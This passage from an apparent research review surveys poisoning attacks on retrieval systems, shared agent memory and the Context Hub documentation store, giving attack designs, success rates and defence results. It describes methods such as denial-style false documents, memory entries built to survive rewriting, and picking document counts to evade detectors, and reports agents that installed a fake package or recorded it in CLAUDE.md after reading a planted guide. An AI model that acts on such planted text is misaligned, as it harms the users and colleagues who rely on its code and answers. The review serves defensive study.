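The correct passages pushed many false ones out of the search results and made those that remained less effective. In the medium expansion, almost half of the passages the model read were still PoisonedRAG's, but the attack succeeded on only 11% of questions. Six of the 13 attacks were designed to make the system refuse to answer, and none of these succeeded more than 13% of the time on any expanded set.

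CorruptRAG held up best, still succeeding 44% of the time on MS-MARCO after the large expansion. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced it for an attacker who can add only one text per question, so each text has to be as persuasive as possible. The text also describes the correct answer as out of date, which can lead the model to discount the correct passages.

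PoisonedRAG reached 62% on the original NQ set, well below the 97% in the first study. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their use of a different model, which was necessary because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2.

The expanded sets matter because real collections vary in how often they repeat a fact. An encyclopedia may give a country's capital on hundreds of pages, while a company's knowledge graph may have a single record for the latest version of identity-client. An attacker can look for facts that appear only once. Repetition helps protect a fact only if the copies come from separate sources, as with price reporters.

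Zhang and colleagues tested false passages written for a simple system on six more advanced designs, including some that search repeatedly, and the passages still worked on many of them. Agents that look up past solutions in a memory database were also highly vulnerable, and existing attacks needed few changes to work on them. FLARE, a design that searches only when the model seems to need it, was much more resistant because it often didn't read the false passages. Attacks were also less effective in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites each question before searching.

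### Attackers who do not know the questions

Most attackers in these studies knew their target questions word for word. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) withheld the users' questions from the attacker and allowed only one false document. The attacker chose a fact from a genuine document to falsify. A language model then guessed what different kinds of reader might ask about that fact, and the attacker revised the false document until it did well in a simulated system. The genuine document stayed in the collection. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three sets of long documents, with GPT-4o mini answering the users' questions.

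Their success rates for the generation stage cover only trials in which the search returned the false document, so the overall rate is the product of the two stages:

| Document set | Search returned the false document | Model then adopted the false claim | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical literature) | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 99.7% | 96% | 96% |
| TiEBe (news events) | 100% | 75% | 75% |

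PoisonedRAG's method achieved 39% overall on BioASQ under the same restrictions. Knowing the exact question therefore helps an attacker, but one who can guess what people will ask may not need it.

Retrieving more passages made almost no difference to how often the model adopted the false claim overall. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 to 20 on BioASQ, the search returned the false document more often, in 95% of trials, up from 76%. But the model adopted the claim in only 63% of the trials where it read the document, down from 78%, so the rate across all trials stayed at about 60%.

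The attack was much weaker when one document had to falsify many facts at once, with overall rates between 16% and 19% on the three sets. An attacker with a single document can apparently corrupt one fact reliably, but not many at once.

An attacker can more easily affect many questions with few entries when the items in a collection are similar. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied systems that store medical images with their reports. When a doctor submits a new scan, the system finds the most similar stored image and gives its report to the model. Chest X-rays look much alike, so an attacker with a sample of the collection can work out which types of image are common. The researchers made one false entry for each of 40 types, and these made up less than 1% of the collection. They altered the images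 too slightly for a person to notice. Because models tend to correct obvious errors, the researchers wrote plausible misjudgements into the reports, such as calling a serious finding moderate.

Across all tasks and models, performance fell by an average of 8.78%. The average is small partly because the search often returned a genuine entry instead. GPT-5's scores on multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays show the difference, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%:

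| What GPT-5 had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| No collection | 75% |
| Clean collection | 81% |
| Poisoned collection | 70% to 72%, depending on the search model |
| Poisoned collection, only questions for which the search returned a false entry | 44% |

GPT-5 did worse with the poisoned collection than with no collection. But the system retrieved only one entry per question, so the model never received a correct report alongside a false one.

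In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues poisoned a store of 60 policy rules for a simulated military system. In this system, a language model reads an operator's command and the three most relevant rules, then assigns tasks to six drones and ground robots. The researchers added one false rule that used words common to many kinds of command. The system retrieved it for 17 of 20 test commands, while an average rule in a store of 61 would be retrieved for only 5% of commands. When the researchers added five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false.

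They counted a mission as failed if a false rule reached the model, whether or not the model obeyed it, so the 85% measures only retrieval and is not comparable with the success rates above. The attacker also knew which embedding model the store used, and the false rule competed with only 60 others rather than millions of passages. Still, a company's list of policies may be just as short, and a false rule retrieved for most commands could affect nearly everything the system does, though it is also easier to discover than one retrieved for a single question.

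### Results on newer models

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested whether one false document of at most 100 words could mislead eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The system retrieved five passages, and the researchers used only questions that it had answered correctly before the attack. These are the success rates of four of their five attacks on 100 NQ questions:

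| Model | PoisonedRAG (states the wrong answer) | Instruction-style injection | CorruptRAG (presents it as an update) | DenialRAG (names and rejects the correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 50% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 92% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 54% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 34% | 60% | 60% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to every attack in the table. The most effective attack varied from model to model, so a test with only one kind of false document can make a model look much safer than it is.

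Earlier attackers usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, for fear that the model would then give it. DenialRAG mentions the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed this denial, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 17 percentage points across four models and three question sets. A correct document may therefore help less if the false one gives a reason to reject its answer.

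These percentages are probably too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the response, so a model that warned its user about the false claim could count as fooled. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked this method on a small, older model, Llama 3 8B. With one false passage, 60 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as unclear. In 2024, Zou and colleagues found that checking whether the attacker's answer appeared agreed well with human judgement, but newer models may discuss conflicting evidence more often, which would make this method less reliable.

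*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. However, Claude gave an unsafe response in only 1 scenario, compared with 5 for GPT-5.3, because it usually acknowledged the planted content without giving harmful instructions that someone could act on. Which of the two models resisted the attack better depends on what counts as success, and with only 15 scenarios, neither difference is strong evidence.

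### How defences performed

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on all their question sets. The table shows six of them on the original NQ set, where correct passages are scarce:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG success rate | CorruptRAG success rate | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Reword the question before searching | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Remove passages with unusual wording | 60% | 89% | 27% |
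| InstructRAG (tells the model to be sceptical) | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG (checks passages against the model's knowledge) | 58% | 69% | 39% |
| RobustRAG (answers from separate groups of passages, then votes) | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG (filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts) | 5% | 4% | 68% |

Filtering by wording failed because language models write false passages as fluently as true ones. RobustRAG halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, but the system still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Judging a defence therefore requires knowing both how many attacks it stops and how many correct answers it restores.

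TrustRAG did best here, but it was much weaker against a single false document. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that all five of their attacks succeeded at least 60% of the time against GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, even with TrustRAG in place. This is probably because TrustRAG finds suspicious passages by grouping similar ones, which works better when five passages make the same false claim than when only one does. A detector that looks for unusual search scores had the opposite weakness. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one false passage but none with five, when false passages filled most of the results. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the number of documents to evade it.

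Defences can also backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, the number of responses that endorsed the false answer on HotpotQA rose from 35 to 61 out of 100. By contrast, InstructRAG's instructions cut the success rate of the instruction-style attack on GPT-5.2 from 92% to 16% on NQ. A company therefore has to test such instructions on the model it uses.

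The question sets may also overstate the effectiveness of defences that rely on what the model already knows. AstuteRAG cut the success rate of the same attack on GPT-5.2 from 92% to 9%, but NQ questions are about facts from Wikipedia, which the model may have learned in training. The model could not have learned about the latest version of a private library this way.

### From one answer to a fleet

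Nearly all of these experiments gave one question at a time to one model. The inference that a false document would mislead a whole fleet of agents is based on their shared index. If a thousand agents send the same question to the same search system, it returns the same passages to all of them, so either all of them retrieve the false document or none do.

Agents that word their questions differently may retrieve different passages, but this gives limited protection against poisoning. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times. On NQ, the share of retrieved passages that were false fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. They also tested the attack on a simple agent that writes its own search terms and can search several times. It succeeded on 72% of questions from NQ, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

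Results for the generation stage are harder to extend to a fleet. A success rate of 75% could mean that a false document fools every agent on three-quarters of the questions, or three-quarters of the agents on every question. In the first case, the agents are all fooled together, so none can raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times, which could help distinguish the two cases, but they reported only averages over all questions. Copies of one model are strongly correlated on other tasks, which makes the first case more likely for a fleet that uses a single model.

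A fleet with several models might fare better. The instruction-style attack succeeded on 92% of NQ questions with GPT-5.2 but on 34% with DeepSeek-V4-flash, so it would succeed 63% of the time on average in a fleet split evenly between the two. The two models would give different answers on at least 58% of the questions, which could alert the owner. But an attacker could plant a second document aimed at DeepSeek.

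All of these success rates also assume that the false document is already in the collection. An attacker has to get it past any review and keep it there until an agent asks the question it targets. This may not be difficult in open collections. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The PoisonedRAG attack needed only five passages per question, so even a review that rejected most false submissions might let enough through.

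## Experiments with memory that many agents write to

Agents that share a memory both read it and write to it, so hostile text or an honest mistake that reaches one agent can end up in a note that the others take as something the team already knows. Most experiments on this follow a single agent over many sessions, and only a few give several users or agents the same memory.

### How a claim loses its origin

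Memory software seldom keeps everything, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Instead, a language model usually condenses each session into short notes, a step known as consolidation. Suppose several coding agents share a memory and work with version 4.2 of identity-client:

1. Agent A finds a forum post that asks, "Does 4.2 skip the expiry check for anyone else? Might just be my setup."
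2. The memory software condenses the session to "identity-client 4.2 skips the expiry check."
3. Agent B reads this note, adds its own check to another program, and saves "Added an expiry check because identity-client 4.2 lacks one."
4. Agent C finds two notes from two agents that agree, and treats the matter as settled.

Nobody has tested the library. Agent B's note only looks like independent confirmation, because both notes go back to one doubtful post, which an attacker could have written. Price feeds have a similar loop, since a liquidation can push down the price that triggered it. That loop is weaker because the liquidation is a real trade, while agent B's note adds no new observation.

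Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested the second step with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Kwon planted a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, although Alice had not been promoted. Both products rewrote the remark as a plain statement of fact in all ten trials, while a control that stored the conversation word for word never did. An agent that controlled access to a system then granted every request from Alice that administrator status would have allowed.

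Hedging the claim in the note mattered more than attributing it to a user. When Kwon put "rumor has it" in front of the claim, four of five models granted no unauthorised requests. Adding "a user states" made little or no difference to four of the models, although it cut Claude Haiku 4.5's unauthorised grants from 81% of requests to 47%. Consolidation therefore tends to remove the wording that would have made the agent cautious.

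The agent also granted requests it should have refused when no one had made a false claim. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. If the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their notes and the agent granted none of 16 requests. If it didn't, the agent granted 11 of 16 with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. These are small, hand-built scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The agent made correct decisions again when it was given a reliable staff directory to check.

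Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both halves of each pair. In one conversation the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source with no right to settle the matter, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. For example, a calendar tool can show that an hour is free, but not that the user has decided to book it. The researchers then had seven models consolidate the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems.

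In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims ended up looking like the user's own facts or decisions. The remaining combination kept none of the claims. The error occurred in 17.8% of cases on average, ranging from 5% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall average is low mainly because the models left the claim out of memory in 74% of cases. They made the error with more than two-thirds of the claims they kept.

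Zhan and colleagues also gave models notes that had already lost their source, along with a task that depended on them. In 50.3% of cases, the models took an action that the original source did not permit. Instructions can reduce this loss of source information. The claim gained authority in 56% of cases when the instructions required the models to keep it, but in only 10% when the models also had to record who said it and whether the user agreed.

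Consolidation can hide an attack as well as an error. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the rewriting may remove openly malicious wording but keep the part that triggers a later action. A person who inspects the memory afterwards would then see an ordinary note.

### From AgentPoison and MINJA to memory that rewrites its input

Two early attacks showed that agent memory could be poisoned. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database. MINJA (2025) showed that an ordinary user could corrupt a shared memory through queries alone. The agent saved records of its exchanges with the attacker and later retrieved them while serving someone else.

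Both attacks work less well on memory that selects and rewrites what it stores. Two unrelated papers from 2026 share the name *MemPoison*, and the one subtitled *Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), retested the older attacks on personal, medical and financial agents. The researchers adapted AgentPoison so that it no longer needed database access, and compared both attacks with a new one designed to survive rewriting. These are the ranges of success rates over the three agents, with one poisoned entry in each memory:

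| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Rewriting therefore stopped attacks that were not designed to survive it, but gave little protection against one that was. The poisoned entry also lasted through 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory merged, updated or forgot entries. The new attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after those rounds.

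The new attack works only when a later query contains a particular phrase, which makes it hard to discover but also limits how many agents a single entry would affect. The phrase could reach an agent in a document or in a user's question.

Wang and colleagues also tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which the model itself helps decide what to save. The attack succeeded every time with three of seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, separate memory software did the saving and Claude only answered questions. The attack succeeded 88% of the time in that setup. The tasks were not identical, but the gap suggests that a model may refuse to save a hostile claim and still rely on it once it is in memory. If so, one agent that saves the claim could mislead every other agent that uses the store, even those that would have refused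 to save it.

### MemoryDojo: one poisoned observation over many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared how five memory systems handle the same kind of attack. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of between 3 and 60 tasks, such as arranging calendar events, paying bills, comparing car rentals and posting messages. Each task takes up one session and goes through the same cycle:

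1. The memory system retrieves notes that seem relevant to the task.
2. The agent, which remembers nothing else from earlier sessions, carries out the task with its tools.
3. The memory system processes a record of the session and saves what it selects.

In the main tests, the researchers added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, as if the agent had opened a malicious email or document, and did not intervene again. The text was meant to make the agent do something easy to detect, such as transfer $10 to a given account or recommend a particular hotel.

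They defined two measures of the attack's effect in sessions after the one in which the hostile text arrived. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it did so. If the attack works on one of a sequence's ten later tasks, the whole sequence counts towards behavioural reach, but only one task in ten counts towards task-level reach.

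The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stayed within one kind of work. In each cell, the first figure is for plain hostile text, and the second for text that another model had refined for that memory system:

| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks that retrieved hostile content | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
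| Graphiti | Sessions, and a graph of facts drawn from them | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | A core text that the agent always sees, and a searchable history | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

The systems differ in what they save and even more in what they return. Four stored some form of the plain hostile text at least 98% of the time, but Mem0 did so only 61% of the time, probably because extracting facts often discarded the instruction. A-MEM searches its session notes, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the whole session, including the hostile text. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only facts from the graph, without the instruction.

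Letta's two plain-text figures, 15% and 17%, are unusually close, which suggests that the attack succeeded in few sequences but affected most of the tasks in them. This would fit a core text that the agent sees every time. With A-MEM, the attack affected many more sequences but succeeded less consistently within each.

When the agent retrieved the plain version of the hostile text, it followed it in only about a quarter of tasks, or 14% with Mem0. Refining the text raised task-level reach by 2 to 31 percentage points. With Letta, the agent obeyed the refined text 64% of the time when it retrieved it, up from 24% for the plain version.

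The refined text had more effect on later tasks than in the session where the agent first read it. With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19% of those first sessions and 44% of later tasks. The other four systems also showed a larger effect on later tasks. A test that stops at the end of the first session would therefore underestimate the attack's effect.

*MemoryDojo* also measured the write-back loop by checking whether retrieved content came from the original entry or from one that the agent had written or altered later. With refined text, at least one later copy turned up in 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved hostile content, depending on the system. The researchers suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Deleting only the original would also leave the copies in place.

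The attack was weaker when the memory already held harmless material. When the researchers loaded about 50 ordinary conversations before the tasks began and mixed the four kinds of work, task-level reach was 5.3% with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, 2.6% with Mem0, 1.5% with Graphiti and zero with Letta. But behavioural reach was still 45% with Memora and 31% with A-MEM. Even an attack that works on only one task in twenty is likely to work eventually if agents keep running tasks.

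The ranking of memory systems also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 mini followed the refined text on 49% of later tasks with Memora and 0.3% with Graphiti, even though Graphiti retrieved the text for 38% of those tasks. Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with all four models tested, so the memory system can matter as much as the model.

### Delayed effects and split attacks

The agents in *MemoryDojo* kept working on related tasks, but a false memory can also stay unused until it becomes relevant in a later, unrelated conversation. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this delay with the models behind commercial assistants, using memory tools modelled on the products' own where possible. The attacker controlled a document that the user asked the assistant to read, and tried to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference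 for a certain brand.

GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 (7.5%) false memories meant to change how it used tools. To study the later stages, the researchers started new conversations without the original document. When they combined all the stages and used separate software to manage the memory, the assistant behaved as the attacker intended in 41% to 74% of conversations, depending on the model. The rate was as high as 66% in tasks that involved actions related to the false memory.

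The other *MemPoison* paper, subtitled *Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Poisoned memory led to the attacker's chosen result 63% of the time on average. GPT-5 was more vulnerable (67%) than the older GPT-4o (55%). Without poisoning, the models completed 94% of the same tasks correctly.

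Gao and colleagues compared three ways harm can enter a memory. A single openly harmful entry succeeded 45% of the time. Claims split over several entries succeeded 52% of the time, even though the agent had to retrieve the pieces together. For instance, one note might mention a new server, another might call it faster, and a third might give its address. Entries that mattered only in a particular situation, such as when preparing a month-end report, succeeded 77% of the time. A reviewer who checks each new note separately could reasonably approve most entries of the last two kinds, which is a problem for defences that screen notes before saving them.

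In the benchmark, text from tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often than text from users. This suggests a risk for shared memory, which consists largely of text from tools and agents, but the benchmark only simulated the other agents' messages.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they tended to correct planted false facts that contradicted what they had learned in training. But companies build memories to hold private facts, such as which customers are on which plan, and this tendency doesn't help with those.

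### Accidental contamination in a shared memory

In all of these newer experiments, either someone planted a false claim or the memory lost information about one user's situation. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had several honest users share a memory and tested how often an instruction that was right for one user would spoil another user's result.

For example, one user asks how many patients a hospital had "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Another user then asks about "last year", meaning the calendar year, and the agent applies the first user's definition without mentioning it. In a simulated Slack workspace, a user agreed with the agent that #general was only for announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it chose #random, which had half as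 many.

The researchers used two shared systems, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases and keeps a shared bank of past questions and solutions, which they tested on two collections of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The Slack agent came from MURMUR, an earlier study of how one user's messages can harm others in a group, and all users shared its conversation history. The researchers designed 34 harmless local rules and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly on its own. They then counted how often the rule changed the result for the worse:

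| Shared system | Meaning of a term | Way of processing data | Working method | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| Slack agent | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% |

Rules about processing data, such as rounding costs, did little harm in Slack because most tasks there produced text rather than calculations. Users would have had trouble noticing many of the errors, since 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% of the failures gave no answer, which users could see.

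The researchers chose rules and tasks that were likely to conflict, so these percentages don't estimate how often colleagues would mislead one another in an ordinary office. They do show that sharing carries its own risk. Vetting contributors or checking facts would not have removed these entries, because each was correct for the person who supplied it. Removing the rules from the saved text nearly eliminated the problem in Slack, but much of it remained in EHRAgent, where the rules were still in the stored program code.

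A written entry can be accurate and still be wrong for most of its readers, because the meaning of "last year" depends on who is asking. This is another difference from price oracles, which can publish one value for everyone because the price of ether at a given moment is the same for every contract.

### Spread between separate memories

Private memory for each agent removes the direct route between users, but agents still exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households in which each person had an assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but they read and wrote files when their users asked, and the users shared those files. The researchers planted hostile text in one file and tracked it as an assistant remembered it and passed it to the next assistant in a new file.

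The first three columns of figures come from 36 simulations with 3 to 12 assistants, and the last from larger ones with 30 assistants and three poisoned files:

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant | Chance that an assistant adopted the goal on reading an infected file | Share infected in larger simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
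| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 90–100% |

Assistants seldom opened an infected file, which was the main thing that slowed the spread. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened carried the attacker's goal. A few widely read files caused many of the infections. In one of the larger runs, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections descended from it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the next infected file could have restarted it.

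The main experiments made the generous assumption that infected assistants could send each new file to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the hostile text to its original form. Without this service, the text degrades as assistants paraphrase it, and a company that blocks connections to unknown sites would block the service too. The attack was also expensive to develop for stronger models. Developing it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

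Sharing a memory does not always spread hostile text between agents, although it might speed the spread, since one entry could reach every agent without anyone passing on a file. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two simulated robots that shared a memory and a planner. When a single request to the model chose both robots' actions, hostile text aimed at one robot also affected the other in all five trials of one test and three of five in a repeat. When each robot had its own request, the spread stopped, although the robots still shared the memory. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that researchers need to check which shared part carries an error before attributing it to the memory.

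Researchers have tested larger populations only in simpler simulations. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a hostile input spread through up to a million simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. Their survey also covers agents that researchers had instructed to pursue harmful goals. These agents could save the goals for a successor, even one running on a different model, and some used shared files when the researchers switched off their memory.

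### How much of this applies to fleets

The experiments differ in what the agents or users had in common:

| Experiment | What was shared | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | One memory | Later users of the same agent |
| *No Attacker Needed* | One memory or conversation history | Later users of the same agent |
| *When Prompts Control Robots* | A memory, a planner and sometimes one request to the model | A second robot |
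| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files, with private memories | Up to 30 assistants |
| *MemoryDojo*, *Hidden in Memory*, and both papers named *MemPoison* | Nothing | One agent in later sessions |

*MemoryDojo* tests a single agent, but its results should carry over to a fleet of identical agents that share one memory, as long as that memory doesn't separate agents or users. Each session starts afresh, and the agent's only recollection of earlier work is what the memory system returns, so replacing the agent with an identical copy between sessions should make no difference. A sequence of 30 sessions is therefore much like 30 identical agents taking turns with one memory.

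In real fleets, many agents write at the same time instead of taking turns, so both false copies and harmless notes would accumulate faster, with opposite effects on attacks. *MemoryDojo* found that copies accompanied stronger attacks and that a full memory weakened attacks, but it didn't vary the number of writers. As in the experiments with document collections, a success rate doesn't show how many agents would fail at once.

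The evidence from shared memory is also older and narrower than the rest. *No Attacker Needed* used only GPT-4o and 34 rules, while most tests on newer models gave each agent its own memory. No experiment in the table had many agents write to one store and also counted how many acted on the same false entry.

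## Knowledge stores for agents in public use

Coding agents can already look up facts in public stores that outsiders help to write. Context Hub takes documentation from anyone, and cq collects lessons that agents learn while they work. Agents and chatbots also rely on Wikipedia and the open web, which are far larger than either. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a false entry in such a store can mislead a model, but there is much less evidence of real harm.

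### How a document reaches agents through Context Hub

A programming interface (API) is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Models often write code for an outdated version of an API. In March 2026 Andrew Ng, who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, launched Context Hub to give coding agents current documentation. Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* reproduces the project's own description, in which a document goes through four steps:

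1. Submit: a contributor writes the document as a text file and proposes it on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers call such a proposal a pull request, and anyone can make one.
2. Merge: a maintainer accepts the proposal, which adds the document to the collection.
3. Fetch: an agent searches the collection, for example for "stripe payments", and downloads a document with a program called chub.
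4. Use: the agent reads the document and writes code based on it.

Agents can attach notes to a document, but the notes stay on the user's machine. Agents can also vote a document up or down, and the votes go to the maintainers. An outsider who wants to mislead other people's agents therefore has to get a document past a maintainer. Contributors can label their own documents as official without proving that they represent the company concerned.

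The collection soon had more than 1,000 documents. By 20 March 2026, 10,636 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project. Stars measure interest, but there is no public count of how many agents fetch documents or how often.

Context Hub also comes with a skill, a file of instructions on when an agent should use Context Hub. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026), a security scan from May 2026, rated the skill safe overall but noted that it instructs the agent to treat fetched documentation as authoritative, which also makes the agent more likely to defer to hostile text.

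### Shmueli's test of a poisoned document

About two weeks after the launch, the developer Mickey Shmueli published a test of what a poisoned document could do. InfoWorld's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester* points out that Shmueli makes an alternative to Context Hub. The alternative, LAP, builds its documentation from official specifications and takes no community contributions, so Shmueli had a commercial interest in showing that such contributions are dangerous. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* discloses this and gives the results of all 240 runs.

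Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used service for payment pages, and one for Plaid Link, a less familiar service that connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide required a package that did not exist (stripe-checkout-guard and plaid-link-verify, respectively) and repeated its name in installation commands and code examples. The guides also included an instruction for the agent to add a rule to CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidance for the coding agent Claude Code. According to the Stripe rule, all payment code had to use the fake package to comply with the card industry's security standard.

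Shmueli never submitted the guides to Context Hub. The agents fetched them from a local copy through the same tool they would have used for the real collection. Shmueli did ten runs for every combination of two APIs, three Claude models and four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Each run took place in an isolated environment with a clean project folder. Afterwards, a script searched the project files for the fake package's name.

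Each row of the table covers 40 runs:

| Model | API | Fake package in the project's code or list of required packages | Fake package added to CLAUDE.md | Warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku | Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest model, used the fake package every time and never mentioned anything suspicious. Sonnet sometimes warned the user but followed the guide anyway. On each API, its warnings and changes to CLAUDE.md total 42 across 40 runs, so at least two runs had both. Opus never put the package in the code, but it recorded the package as a project requirement in 15 of the Stripe runs. Developers usually share CLAUDE.md along with the rest of the project's files, so a change to it can reach colleagues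 and their agents even if they have never used Context Hub.

Higher effort levels helped in some ways. Sonnet used the fake package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Opus warned the user in 12 of 40 runs at the lower levels and 27 of 40 at the higher ones. But on Stripe, Opus changed CLAUDE.md in 5 of 20 runs at the lower levels and 10 of 20 at the higher ones.

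Shmueli suggests that models were less suspicious of the Stripe guide because so many genuine packages exist for Stripe. The two guides also differed in structure, so the test can't show that this was the reason.

Shmueli repeated the same task ten times at each setting, which is close to giving it to ten identical agents, so the results give some indication of how a whole fleet would behave. In a fleet running on Haiku, every agent would probably have installed the package without any warning. In a fleet running on Sonnet, about half of the agents would have warned their users, so an owner who collected the warnings could have found the false guide quickly.

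The test has several limits. Shmueli told the agents to always look up documentation with chub and to follow its setup steps, and did not test them without these instructions. The results therefore apply to agents whose users have already endorsed the store. Shmueli identifies the models only by family name, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. The packages did not exist, so nobody's machine ran hostile code.

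The runs did not show that the rule would spread to other developers, which Shmueli also describes as proven. Agents changed the file that would carry the rule, but each run began with a clean folder, and no second agent read the changed file, so the runs did not test whether another agent would obey the rule. No one tested whether a maintainer would have accepted the guides, either.

### The maintainers' response and a similar flaw in Context7

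Shmueli's evidence about the review stage comes from the project's public record. Maintainers merged documentation within hours, and some core team members merged their own. Three proposed security improvements had received no review, including one that would have checked whether anyone had altered a document on its way to the agent. The team member assigned to a detailed vulnerability report from 12 March had not replied publicly. In SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, Shmueli reports finding no sign of automated scanning but adds that the team may do checks that outsiders can't see.

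Shmueli criticized Context Hub for having no security policy file telling people how to report a flaw, but this may be wrong. The Ecosyste.ms record from 20 March, the day Shmueli's audit began, lists such a file. The file would not stop a false document, though it would make the project look less careless.

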